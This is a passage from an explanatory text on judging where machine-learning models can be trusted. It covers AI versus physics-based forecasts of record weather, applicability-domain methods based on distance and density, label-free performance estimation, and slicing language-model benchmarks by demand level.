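Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, ran a global test using ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. For each land grid point and calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed from 1979 to 2017, the training period for nearly all the AI models. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid point and time counts separately, so one heatwave can produce thousands of records.

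One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all days, the three AI models had smaller errors than HRES for wind, and GraphCast and FuXi also had smaller errors for temperature at most forecast ranges. On record-breaking events alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. Tests on data from 2018, and on versions of two of the models set up for daily forecasting, gave the same ranking.

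Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a structural problem with extrapolation. The AI models behaved as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, which physical equations do not have. Zhang calls this cap an "implicit ceiling" in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*.

### Choosing cases by how they turned out

Rain rate and record heat are different kinds of slice because a driver can check the rain before relying on a detector, but record heat is known only after it happens. Slicing by outcome can make a good forecast look bad, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

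Suppose 100 days have the same weather map. The best possible forecaster knows that the temperature will be 34 °C on 10 of the days, 36 °C on 20, 38 °C on 40, 40 °C on 20 and 42 °C on 10, but can't tell which day will be which. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the average, 38 °C. The old record is 39 °C.

| Forecast | Typical error (root mean square), all 100 days | Typical error, the 30 record days |
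|---|---|---|
| Always 38 °C | 2.2 °C | 2.8 °C |
| Always 41 °C | 3.7 °C | 1.0 °C |

On the record days, the best forecast is too low every time, and a forecaster who always exaggerates appears better. The shortfall also grows with the margin, averaging 2.7 degrees over all 30 record days and 4 degrees over the ten days at 42 °C. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, and here it arises without any cap or failure to extrapolate. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that, for a fixed state of knowledge, selecting more extreme outcomes never reduces the amount by which an ideal average forecast appears too low.

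The three AI models are prone to this because their developers trained them to minimise squared or absolute error, which pulls a forecast towards the middle of the possible outcomes. HRES is a single run of the physical equations and gives one of many possible outcomes, so it can forecast an extreme value. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that on record days HRES was warmer than the average of the centre's set of physical forecasts more than 80% of the time. HRES's smaller error on those days doesn't make it the better forecast overall.

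Choosing held-out data by outcome is still reasonable when the goal is to find particular outcomes. Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, removed the 5% of materials with the highest values of a property from the training data, because chemists often look for such materials. Their method predicts a new material's value from a known material and the difference between the two. In one database, its average error on the held-out values for stiffness under compression was 46 gigapascals, compared with 58 for the best of three rivals. Of the candidates the new method ranked highest, 60% belonged at the top, compared with 14% to 22% for the rivals, when mistakes about ordinary materials were weighted by how common such materials are. The 60% is useful to chemists because they can see the ranking before they decide which materials to make.

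Zhang and colleagues knew of the forecaster's dilemma and ran a similar check. In cases where both HRES and the daily-forecasting version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, HRES again had smaller errors. They also compared the models on both false alarms and missed records. So the dilemma alone isn't enough to dismiss their result.

### Which record of the weather?

The dataset used as truth matters at least as much. In most of their comparisons, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but checked HRES against its own starting conditions. This common practice is meant to avoid penalising a model for small differences between datasets. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and checked every model against both datasets. The table shows the errors in two-day forecasts of records identified in ERA5.

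| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES's starting conditions (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES's starting conditions (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES is either the worst model or the best on the same events and forecasts, depending on which reference is used. This reversal also appeared where HRES and an AI model had both predicted a heat record, so selection by outcome can't explain it. For wind, HRES still does best on observed records under either reference. The evidence for a weakness in the AI models is therefore much stronger for wind than for heat, although the AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5 on wind records that both had predicted.

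### Forecasts that give a range

A fairer test uses ensembles, which produce dozens of possible futures instead of one. If 15 of 50 members exceed the old record, the forecast gives a 30% chance of a new one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and both missed records and false alarms raise the score. On the 100 imaginary days, forecasting a 30% chance every day scores 0.21, while always predicting a record scores 0.70.

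Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on weather over land in 2022, using ERA5 records from 1979 to 2021. Their main score extends the same idea to how far each forecast and outcome went beyond the record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains fell to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles were 16–19% better, but the fourth, GenCast-mini, a small version of a Google DeepMind model, was 29% worse.

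If the AI models could not predict temperatures far beyond past records, their advantage over the physics-based ensemble should shrink as events go further past those records. For heat it grew, to between 55% and 62% for temperatures at least two local standard deviations past the record. But only 28 cases went that far, some perhaps from the same heatwave, and much of the gain came from days without such heat. The physics-based ensemble predicted these extreme records about eight times too often. On the 28 cases, one of the best AI ensembles, Google's WeatherNext 2, had an error 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's when judged on its whole range of forecasts. Fewer false alarms help anyone who has to act on warnings, but they are weak evidence that a model predicts unprecedented heat well when it comes. The evidence is stronger for cold, because at the same distance past the record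 all four AI ensembles also did better on the events that happened.

Wessel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about heat with a finer grid and two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and a full-size version of GenCast. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for record heat in 2022 were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based scores by 14%, so part of the gap is removable bias. Depending on the forecast range, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles.

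These figures come from checks against HRES's starting conditions, which were also used to train or adjust the AI models. Against ERA5, the AI advantage was inconsistent. The two datasets shared only 317,268 heat records, out of 795,818 in one and 622,799 in the other. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles still led, by 7% to 10% three days ahead and by 16% to 19% half a day later, when it was daytime over most of the land. But they missed about half of the station records completely, and the physics-based ensemble missed 62% to 63%.

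*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers. It found that AI models were competitive on extremes that resemble their training data, but that physics-based models were generally better on records and on the strength of very intense events. Only a handful of the papers dealt with records, and the most comprehensive test among them was by Zhang and colleagues. The review excluded preprints, including both ensemble studies, and it notes that almost all tests on records had used models that give a single forecast. It recommends reporting ordinary extremes and records separately, starting all models from the same conditions, and checking them against independent data such as weather station measurements.

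The claim that AI models generally fail beyond past records no longer holds for heat and cold, but their ability to forecast the strength of record winds remains in doubt. Neither ensemble study establishes that the models extrapolate, because conditions that set a local record may already appear elsewhere in a model's global training data. In 2024, Dubai had roughly twice as much rain as the region's maximum in the training data, yet two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead. The researchers who studied the case, cited by Messori and colleagues, attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data. Another model struggled to predict the most powerful tropical cyclones after researchers removed all strong ones, worldwide, from its training data.

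## How can a new input be placed inside or outside the trusted range?

A driver can measure the rain before relying on a pedestrian detector, but most new inputs differ from the training data in many features at once, and no single feature is enough to judge how unfamiliar they are. Distance from the training data combines these differences into one number. A user can compute it without knowing the right answer, before deciding whether to trust a prediction.

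### Distance as a slicing variable

To slice by distance, a tester calculates how far each test example lies from the training data, sorts the examples into groups by distance and measures the error in each group. Suppose a pedestrian detector's errors are 3%, 5%, 9% and 16% in four groups of 1,000 photographs, from nearest to farthest. With an error limit of 12%, the trusted operating range ends about where the fourth group begins. Narrower groups would show more precisely where the error passes 12%, but each would contain fewer examples.

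Askanazi and Grinberg (2023), in *Distance-based Analysis of Machine Learning Prediction Reliability for Datasets in Materials Science*, applied this procedure to 12 small datasets, seven from materials science and five on other subjects, such as bicycle hire and energy use. They measured distance by

D = 1/(1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₙ)

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances from the input to each training example. An input with four training examples at distance 2 has a D of 0.5. An input with one at distance 1 and three at distance 4 has a D of 0.57, so it counts as slightly farther away even though its nearest neighbour is closer.

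The error rose with D in 11 of the 12 datasets, smoothly in about half of them and with large fluctuations in the rest. In the datasets examined most closely, the farthest groups contained all the worst errors, even though D was only two to three times as large there as in the nearest groups.

The result can depend on how the tester measures distance. If a table lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, a difference in temperature counts twice. Askanazi and Grinberg removed such overlaps by transforming the features to be uncorrelated, and gave more weight to the features that most affected the model's predictions. In four datasets, these steps turned a weak or absent relation between distance and error into a strong one.

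### The area of applicability

Ecologists often train a model on measurements from a few hundred sites and use it to map a whole continent, or even the world. One global map of soil nematodes, which are tiny worms, includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, where the training data had no sites. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, propose marking out an "area of applicability" on such maps, meaning the area in which the model's cross-validation error holds on average. They compare each new place with the training sites as follows:

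1. Rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data.
2. Multiply each feature by its importance to the model, such as how much the error rises when someone shuffles that feature's values.
3. Find the distance from the new place to the nearest training site in these weighted features.
4. Divide by the average distance between training sites.

The result is the dissimilarity index, which is 0 if a training site has the same features as the new place. An index above 1 means that the new place is farther from its nearest training site than two training sites typically are from each other.

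Suppose a model has two features, temperature with an importance of 3 and rainfall with an importance of 2. A new place is 0.9 standard deviations warmer and 1.8 standard deviations wetter than its nearest training site. The weighted differences are 2.7 and 3.6, so the distance is √(2.7² + 3.6²) = 4.5. If the average distance between training sites is 5, the index is 4.5/5 = 0.9.

To decide whether 0.9 is too high, Meyer and Pebesma also calculate the index for every training site. Each site's nearest neighbour is itself, so they measure the distance to the nearest site in a different cross-validation fold. Cross-validation tested the model over these distances, so the cross-validation error does not estimate the model's error at places farther away.

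The 2020 version of the method sets the limit at the 95th percentile of the training sites' values. The version published in 2021 uses the box-plot rule for stray points, according to Mahoney (2023), in *waywiser*, a paper on software for checking such maps:

limit = 75th percentile + 1.5 × interquartile range

The interquartile range is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the training values have a 75th percentile of 0.4 and an interquartile range of 0.2, the upper limit is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7, so the new place, at 0.9, falls outside the trusted range.

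### How well the limit works

Meyer and Pebesma tested the 2020 version on 972 simulated mapping tasks, in which they knew the true value everywhere in Europe. They calculated 81 invented environmental variables from real climate data, sampled each at 25 to 100 random sites and trained a random forest on the samples. Inside the area of applicability, the true error differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. Outside it, the true error was considerably larger. The match was this close partly because they chose the percentile (the 95th) that gave the best match in these same simulations. The results also don't directly test the later box-plot rule.

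In one task with 50 sites and values between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square error in cross-validation was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The index correlated at 0.71 with the size of the true error, or at 0.62 without the importance weights.

The choice of folds affects both the error and the limit. In a second version of this task, the team placed ten training sites around each of the 50 locations.

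| Folds | Cross-validation error | True error inside the area |
|---|---|---|
| Random sites | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Whole clusters | 0.039 | 0.043 |

With random folds, nearly every site has a close neighbour in another fold, so the limit is low and the area includes only places very similar to the training sites. Leaving out whole clusters gives a larger area and a larger error estimate. Each estimate is about right for its own area, but a mapmaker who combined the larger area with the smaller estimate would understate the true error by half.

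Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*, recommend grouping sites into folds so that the distances between held-out and training sites resemble the distances between places on the map and the training sites. For a model of the number of plant species in South America, the typical error was 24 species with random folds and 33 with matched folds.

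### From an average error to a limit

The area of applicability is where a user should expect a model's error to be about the same as its cross-validation error, which may be too high for the area to serve as a trusted operating range. If the cross-validation error is 20% and the user's limit is 12%, the user needs to know how the error changes with the index.

The CAST software estimates this by calculating the cross-validation error within a sliding window of index values and fitting a smooth curve to the results. Because ordinary cross-validation may include few examples with a high index, the software can repeat it with many sets of folds made from clusters of similar sites, starting with three large clusters and ending with one site per fold. The curve gives an expected error for each place on the map, and the user can exclude places where that error exceeds the limit.

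The index also ignores how many training examples are nearby. Suppose two inputs both have an index of 0.5, but one has a single training example within the limit of 0.7 and the other has 40. If that single example has the wrong value, no others nearby can offset the error. Meyer and colleagues therefore added local data density, the number of training examples within the limit. They assume predictions are less certain where this number is low, but they don't test this in their paper.

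### Measuring density directly

In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025) base the whole decision on density. They object that a selector describes only one connected region, though a model may work well in several separate ones. A convex hull can also contain a lot of empty space, such as the middle of a circle of training examples.

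Their method puts a small bump of fixed width on each training example and adds the bumps together to estimate density, much like the density map that helped explain why most of the 700 held-out groups of materials were easy. Then

dissimilarity = 1 − (density at the new input)/(highest density at any training example)

An input's dissimilarity is 0 where the training examples are densest and 1 where no training example is within reach. The input counts as inside the trusted range if its dissimilarity is below a chosen cut-off.

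The team tested the method on four types of model and five datasets, four on materials and one artificial. Some tests used random folds, and others left out large clusters so that the test examples would be unfamiliar. A prediction counted as accurate if its error was smaller than the typical error from always guessing the mean. The table shows the results for random forests.

| Dataset | Accurate, all predictions | Accurate, predictions inside | Accurate predictions kept |
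|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of atoms in metals | 57% | 96% | 89% |
| Artificial data | 73% | 93% | 86% |
| Radiation damage in steel | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Strength of steel | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Superconductors | 62% | 62% | 100% |

The method worked well on the first two datasets. On the other three, the chosen cut-off accepted almost every prediction. The team had chosen each cut-off to maximise the F1 score, which rewards keeping accurate predictions as well as rejecting bad ones. On the steel strength data, accepting every prediction gives an F1 of 0.78, the same score the method achieved. Of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, 18 had an F1 of at least 0.7, but in seven the cut-off did no better than accepting everything. Density still helped to rank the predictions in these cases, so a user who wanted fewer bad ones could choose a stricter cut-off, though it would also reject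 some good ones.

In 18 of the 20 combinations, the best cut-off rounded to 1.00. Any inputs that such a cut-off rejects have almost no training examples nearby, so it works much like a simple distance rule.

The error on a single example depends partly on chance, so Schultz and colleagues also sorted the test examples into ten groups by dissimilarity and measured the error in each. In 16 of the 20 combinations, a single dissimilarity cut-off separated the groups where the model did better than guessing the average from those where it didn't. This is good evidence that error rises with dissimilarity, but the team chose and scored each cut-off on the same groups, which they acknowledge can overfit.

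### Accurate predictions and accurate error bars

A separate test checks the error bars, which estimate how far off each prediction is likely to be. Schultz and colleagues divided each actual error by its error bar. If the error bars are right, the results follow a standard bell curve, with about two-thirds between −1 and 1. They measured the gap between this curve and the results in each of the ten groups. A group passed if its gap was smaller than that of a crude model that always predicts the average and uses the overall spread of the data as its error bar.

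A prediction that is off by 50 can pass this test if its error bar is also about 50. A chemist can still use it, because the wide error bar is a warning to measure the property before relying on the prediction. A bad prediction with a small error bar is more dangerous because it comes without that warning.

Density was less successful at separating good error bars from bad ones. A single cut-off did so perfectly in 9 of the 20 combinations, including all five random forests, and the F1 was above 0.7 in 11. The accuracy and error-bar tests can also give very different ranges. For the random forest on the diffusion data, groups passed the accuracy test up to a dissimilarity of nearly 1, but the error-bar cut-off was 0.46. Anyone relying on the error bars would therefore need to use the smaller range.

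Beating the average is also an easy standard. On the artificial data, the team tried a limit a quarter as large, and 97% of the predictions inside the new cut-off met that limit. At a hundredth of the original limit, only 19% did. Density could be used to separate familiar regions from unfamiliar ones, but not to identify the few extremely accurate predictions.

The method also works less well with many features. F1 on the diffusion data was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000. Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024) published random forests for 33 materials properties in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*. They mostly used 25 features, and each model comes with error bars and a density-based guide to its domain.

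### Uncertainty and learned error predictors

A user can check the model's own uncertainty instead of measuring distance or density. In a random forest, a common measure is the spread of the trees' predictions. But beyond the edge of the training data, each tree keeps returning a value it learned near the edge, so the predictions can be close together and still be wrong. In the simulated map with 50 sites, the pattern of spread did not match the pattern of true errors. CHGNet's uncertainty was also a poor predictor of its failures.

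Another option is to train a second model to predict the first one's error, with distance and uncertainty among its inputs. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that predicts nitrogen oxide emissions. The study had operating data from 57 turbines but measured emissions from only one.

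Their emissions model also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, which it learns from the size of its errors during training. The second model predicts the error from four signals:

- the distance from the training data in the emissions model's representation space
- the total uncertainty of the prediction
- the disagreement between several copies of the emissions model
- the learned confidence

The team converts the predicted error into a trust score from 0 to 100 and sorts the scores into high, medium and low.

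| Trust | Measured turbine: predictions | Measured turbine: average error | Other turbines: predictions | Other turbines: average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,401 | 0.22 | 111,652 | 6.07 |
| Medium | 68 | 0.77 | 128,825 | 6.87 |
| Low | 4 | 1.11 | 9,346 | 5.95 |

On the measured turbine, error rose as trust fell, but only four predictions had low trust. Keeping only the 10% of predictions with the highest learned confidence, without using the other signals, reduced the average error from 0.202 to 0.070.

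On the other turbines, the low-trust predictions were, on average, the nearest to the training data, so a limit on distance alone would have accepted many of them. Nobody measured these turbines' emissions, so it is unknown whether accepting those predictions would have been a mistake. More than half of the predictions for these turbines had medium or low trust, compared with about 1% on the measured turbine. The second model is itself extrapolating here, because it was trained on errors from only one turbine. Potts and colleagues describe the score as an estimate of reliability and want to test it on more turbines once they have measurements.

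Distance and density are easier to use with few measured errors, because the user mainly has to set a limit. A learned predictor can also detect unreliable predictions close to the training data, but it needs examples of errors from conditions like those in which people will use it.

### Estimating performance without labels

A hospital that installs a new scanner may want to know a model's overall accuracy on the new images before any doctor has labelled them. It can estimate this by reweighting the per-slice errors if the important slices are known. It can also estimate accuracy from the model's confidence in its answers.

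One such method starts with labelled images from the old scanner. Suppose the model is right on 90% of them. The tester finds the threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on 90% of these images, say 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 78% of the new images, its estimated accuracy on them is 78%.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea in a tool called MOVAL. A single threshold can give the right overall accuracy while overestimating accuracy on common classes and underestimating it on rare ones. MOVAL therefore sets a separate threshold, or another kind of adjustment, for each predicted class. It then averages the results of several methods.

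The team tested MOVAL on six tasks in 6,572 settings. Some used images from other hospitals or scanners, and others used artificially distorted images. The table shows how many percentage points the estimates were from the true values in the three classification tasks.

| Measure | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Sensitivity (share of true cases found) | 19.4 | 15.8 |
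| Precision (share of positive answers that are right) | 27.3 | 24.1 |

The accuracy estimates are good enough to detect a large drop. On photographs of skin lesions from seven other collections, MOVAL's estimates were off by 3.9 points on average, compared with 20.8 points for the model's unadjusted confidence. But an estimated error of 10% would not show that the true error is below 12%, since the estimates are typically off by about 3 points. The precision estimates are too rough for most decisions. The team also used different combinations of methods for different tasks and measures, and a user with a new task may not choose as good a combination.

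MOVAL is meant for changes in image acquisition, such as a new scanner. It works best if the labels keep their meaning and the patients resemble those in the labelled data. No method can work under every change. For example, if two hospitals had identical images but different correct answers, the model would have the same confidence in both, so the performance estimates would also be the same. Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample of new images after a severe change, and manual review if the confidence measures disagree.

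### Does near mean safe?

Inputs close to the training data can still get bad predictions. Askanazi and Grinberg found no trend between error and distance from the training data in the forest fire dataset, the one exception among the 12. They think the recorded features contain too little information about how much forest will burn, so having many similar fires in the training data doesn't help much.

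The same problem can affect single inputs in a good dataset. Suppose two molecules have solubilities of −2 and −6 on a logarithmic scale but identical features, so a model has to give both the same prediction. If it predicts −4, it is off by 2 for each molecule, although the dissimilarity index is 0. The solubility study found many such cases, and a distance limit can't exclude them without also excluding the ordinary molecules around them.

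Distant inputs can also get good predictions, as many of the unusual molecules in the solubility study did. A straight line fitted to data that follow a linear trend stays accurate far beyond the range of those data if the trend continues. Meyer and Pebesma give an invented example in which the error does not rise steadily as the index grows. They treat predictions outside the area as uncertain, not necessarily wrong. Whether to discard such predictions depends on how harmful a mistake would be and whether another method is available.

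The simulations used to test the area of applicability suited distance as a guide to error, because the climate features almost completely determined the simulated outcomes. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relation between distance and error when the features predict the outcome poorly. They also note that replacing a feature by its logarithm leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can greatly change the distances, so the boundary depends partly on how the features are recorded.

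Comparing error with distance from the training data can still help a developer decide what to fix. If errors are large only far from the training data, more examples from those regions should help. If errors are large close to it, the likely cause is missing features or an unsuitable model. Askanazi and Grinberg suggest trying several kinds of model in that case. If they all fail in the same way, the features are probably at fault.

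### What the OECD requires of chemical models

The OECD requires a chemical model to have a defined domain, which could be a selector, a limit on the dissimilarity index or a density cut-off. Under a separate principle, it also calls for measures of how well the model fits its data and predicts new cases, so a well-defined domain is not enough by itself.

Suppose an assessor uses the OECD's 2023 framework to check individual predictions from a model with an index limit of 0.7. A substance with an index of 0.9 lies outside the domain, so the model's validation results give little support for that prediction. A company that wants to rely on it needs other evidence, such as a laboratory test. A substance with an index of 0.3 lies inside the domain, but the assessor still has to check whether the model's error on similar substances is small enough for the decision.

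## Can slices map what a language model can be trusted to do?

A pedestrian detector does one job, so a tester can slice its inputs by light and weather. People ask a general-purpose language model about law, chemistry and cooking, and evaluators usually slice its results by topic or by benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers). Topics and benchmarks make poor slices because each mixes easy and hard tasks. "Mathematics" includes both 7 × 8 and olympiad problems, so the model's error on that slice depends largely on the proportion of each in the test.

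"Reasoning" is just as broad a label. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed ADeLe, a method that slices questions by what answering them requires. In the supplement to a revised version, published in *Nature* in 2026, they compare the scores of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on several tests that researchers have used to measure reasoning. The model got nearly everything right on GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems. On OlymMATH, which consists of olympiad problems, it got 62% of the easier part right and 13% of the harder part. Depending on which score people read, they could conclude that the model reasons well or that it can't reason at all.

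The difficulty of some of these tests also has little to do with reasoning. GPQA, a set of expert science questions, mainly requires specialist knowledge, and its harder subset demands slightly less reasoning than the full set. In another test, researchers gave models puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg, and added discs until the models failed. Each extra disc makes the solution longer but doesn't change the rule for finding it.

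### Dividing topics more finely

One remedy is to split each topic into narrower skills. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill each question requires, then clusters the descriptions repeatedly to form a tree. The root is the whole benchmark, a branch might be geometry, and a smaller branch might be volumes of solids. Each node is a slice with a short description. EvalTree reports the nodes where the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen level.

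Researchers tested how well EvalTree locates weaknesses by planting some in simulated results for a set of competition mathematics problems and a collection of real chatbot conversations. EvalTree identified the planted weaknesses more precisely and completely than earlier methods did. Training data chosen to match the weaknesses it found in real models also improved those models more than data chosen in other ways.

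A large tree has many nodes, so some will look weak by chance, as most of the apparent weaknesses in the JANUS audits did. Even a narrow skill can mix easy and hard questions, since finding a volume may take one line or two pages. And a tree built from one benchmark has no nodes for the kinds of task the benchmark leaves out.

### Eighteen scales

ADeLe rates every question on the same 18 scales, whatever its topic. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more skill or knowledge. Atypicality measures how unlikely the question, or one like it, is to have appeared before. Volume measures how long a competent person would need to answer it. A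 question with ten easy additions, marked right only if all ten are right, has a higher volume than a question with one, but requires the same level of quantitative reasoning.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5, which covers level 5 and above. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. Zhou and colleagues aimed for similar spacing on all the scales. Their rule of thumb is that at least 95% of random groups of 10ᴸ people should contain someone who can answer a level-L question. By that rule, about 3 people in 1,000 can answer a level-3 question, and about 3 in 100,000 can answer a level-5 question. The levels come from written descriptions with examples, and nobody has measured whether people's success rates follow this pattern.

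The team collected questions from 20 benchmarks, most of them presented at AI conferences in 2024, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year, rate each question on each scale. They used GPT-4o to filter out questions that seemed ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered, and dropped those where two language models disagreed about whether an answer was right. This left 16,108 questions and 289,944 ratings. They then gave these questions to 15 language models.

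The team left out tasks that need long answers or have several valid ones, because a language model can't grade them reliably. The results are therefore poor evidence about essays, legal drafting or long projects.

### Slices with one dominant demand

Six levels on each of 18 scales allow about 100 trillion combinations, so 16,108 questions can't cover them all. Questions that make only one demand are also rare. A chemistry question, for example, usually requires comprehension and some reasoning too.

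Zhou and colleagues use "dominant slices". The slice for logical reasoning at level 3 contains the questions rated 3 for logical reasoning and no higher than 3 on any other scale. It excludes a question that also needs level-5 medical knowledge, because a model might fail that question for lack of medical knowledge. Questions can be rated without the answer, so these slices can define a trusted operating range.

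Each slice still doesn't isolate a single demand. A question rated 4 for both logic and natural science belongs to both level-4 slices, so a wrong answer lowers both curves. The scales are also correlated in this set of questions, and the same model could have different curves on a set with different correlations. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and want future versions to include more questions that make only a few demands.

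Reporting results by level within a scale solves much of the problem with topic scores. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, averaged 62% on the questions where natural science was the dominant demand. If each of the 699 questions at level 5 appeared 500 times in the test, the model's average would drop below 40%, even though its success rate at each level would not change. A user with per-level results can apply the reweighting formula to the mix of levels they expect.

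### What "ability" means

For each model and scale, Zhou and colleagues fit a curve to the success rates at the different levels:

success at level d = 1/(1 + e^(s(d − a)))

The slope s determines how steeply success falls as the demand rises. The position a, called the model's ability, is the level at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 can do only about half of level-4 questions. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

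An error rate of 50% is far too high for most uses. To find the highest level at which the model succeeds with probability p, rearrange the formula:

d = a − ln(p/(1 − p))/s

Two imaginary models both have an ability of 4.3, but one has a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 2.

| Success required | Highest level, slope 1 | Highest level, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
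| 95% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 99% | none | 2.0 |

For a user with an error limit of 12%, the first model's trusted range ends at level 2 and the second's at level 3. With a limit of 1%, the first model has no trusted range. The two models would look identical on a chart that shows only abilities, so drawing a trusted range also requires the slope or the success rate measured at each level.

Flat curves cause another problem. To avoid negative values, Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. This area is close to the 50% level if the model gets almost every level-0 question right. But a weak model with a slope of 0.5 and a 50% level of −1 gets an ability of 0.9, even though it succeeds on only 38% of questions at level 0 and fewer at every higher level.

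### Beyond the hardest questions

Some level-5 slices are tiny. Applied science has 1,390 questions, but identifying relevant information has only 23, attention 19 and understanding other minds 13. If a model gets 7 of those 13 right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 29% to 77%. Zhou and colleagues reply that they fit the curve to all the levels together, so the uncertainty at any one level matters less. They also give less weight to slices with fewer than 100 questions. This protects the curve from a few odd results, but it also makes the curve at level 5 depend mostly on easier questions.

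There are no separate slices above level 5, yet the strongest models have abilities above 5 on some scales. To make the curve come down, the team adds an artificial point at level 20, where it assumes success is zero, and gives that point half of the total weight in the fit. The team considers this assumption plausible because, by its rule of thumb, nearly everyone who has ever lived would fail a level-20 question. But even if success reaches zero by level 20, it could fall to 50% at level 6 or at level 15.

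Suppose a model gets 80%, 78%, 76% and 74% right at levels 2 to 5, with plenty of questions at each level. A curve fitted to only these four results reaches 50% at about level 14. Adding the artificial point makes a least-squares fit reach 50% at about level 7.6. The new curve also fits the real data worse, giving 85% at level 2, where the model got 80%. The artificial point hardly affects a curve that is already steep, but when the curve is flat, the general problem of extrapolation becomes severe. A user setting an error limit should compare that limit directly with the measured success rates and treat abilities above 5 as rough rankings.

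The paper proposes collecting harder questions. It also proposes keeping the present scales and adding a second set of descriptions, used only to divide questions already rated 5 into levels from 5 to 10 and above. Old and new results would remain comparable.

### Can a language model rate the questions?

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the authors rated 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each question. They settled large disagreements by discussion and small ones by majority vote. Their measure of agreement is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they choose at random, and researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. GPT-4o's agreement with the group's final ratings averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.75 on every scale. Before discussion, the human raters agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.83.

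People who wrote or worked on the scales may agree more readily than outsiders would, but the *Nature* supplement has some evidence that doesn't depend on them. The team also had DeepSeek-V3, another large model, rate the questions, and its ratings predicted which ones the 15 models would get right almost as accurately as GPT-4o's did. Predictions were moderately worse with ratings from a Llama model about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V3. Shuffling the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions hardly changed GPT-4o's ratings.

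A more specific worry is that GPT-4o both rated and answered the questions, so its curves will be misleading if it misrates the same questions that it gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues compared its rating errors with its wrong answers and found an average correlation of −0.06, which they take as little or no association. However, that average combines correlations ranging from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied science. With 50 questions, a correlation beyond about 0.28 in either direction arises by chance only 5% of the time, so about one would be expected among the 18 scales, but there were five. On some scales, GPT-4o's ratings may therefore be less independent of its failures than the average suggests.

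### Predicting single answers

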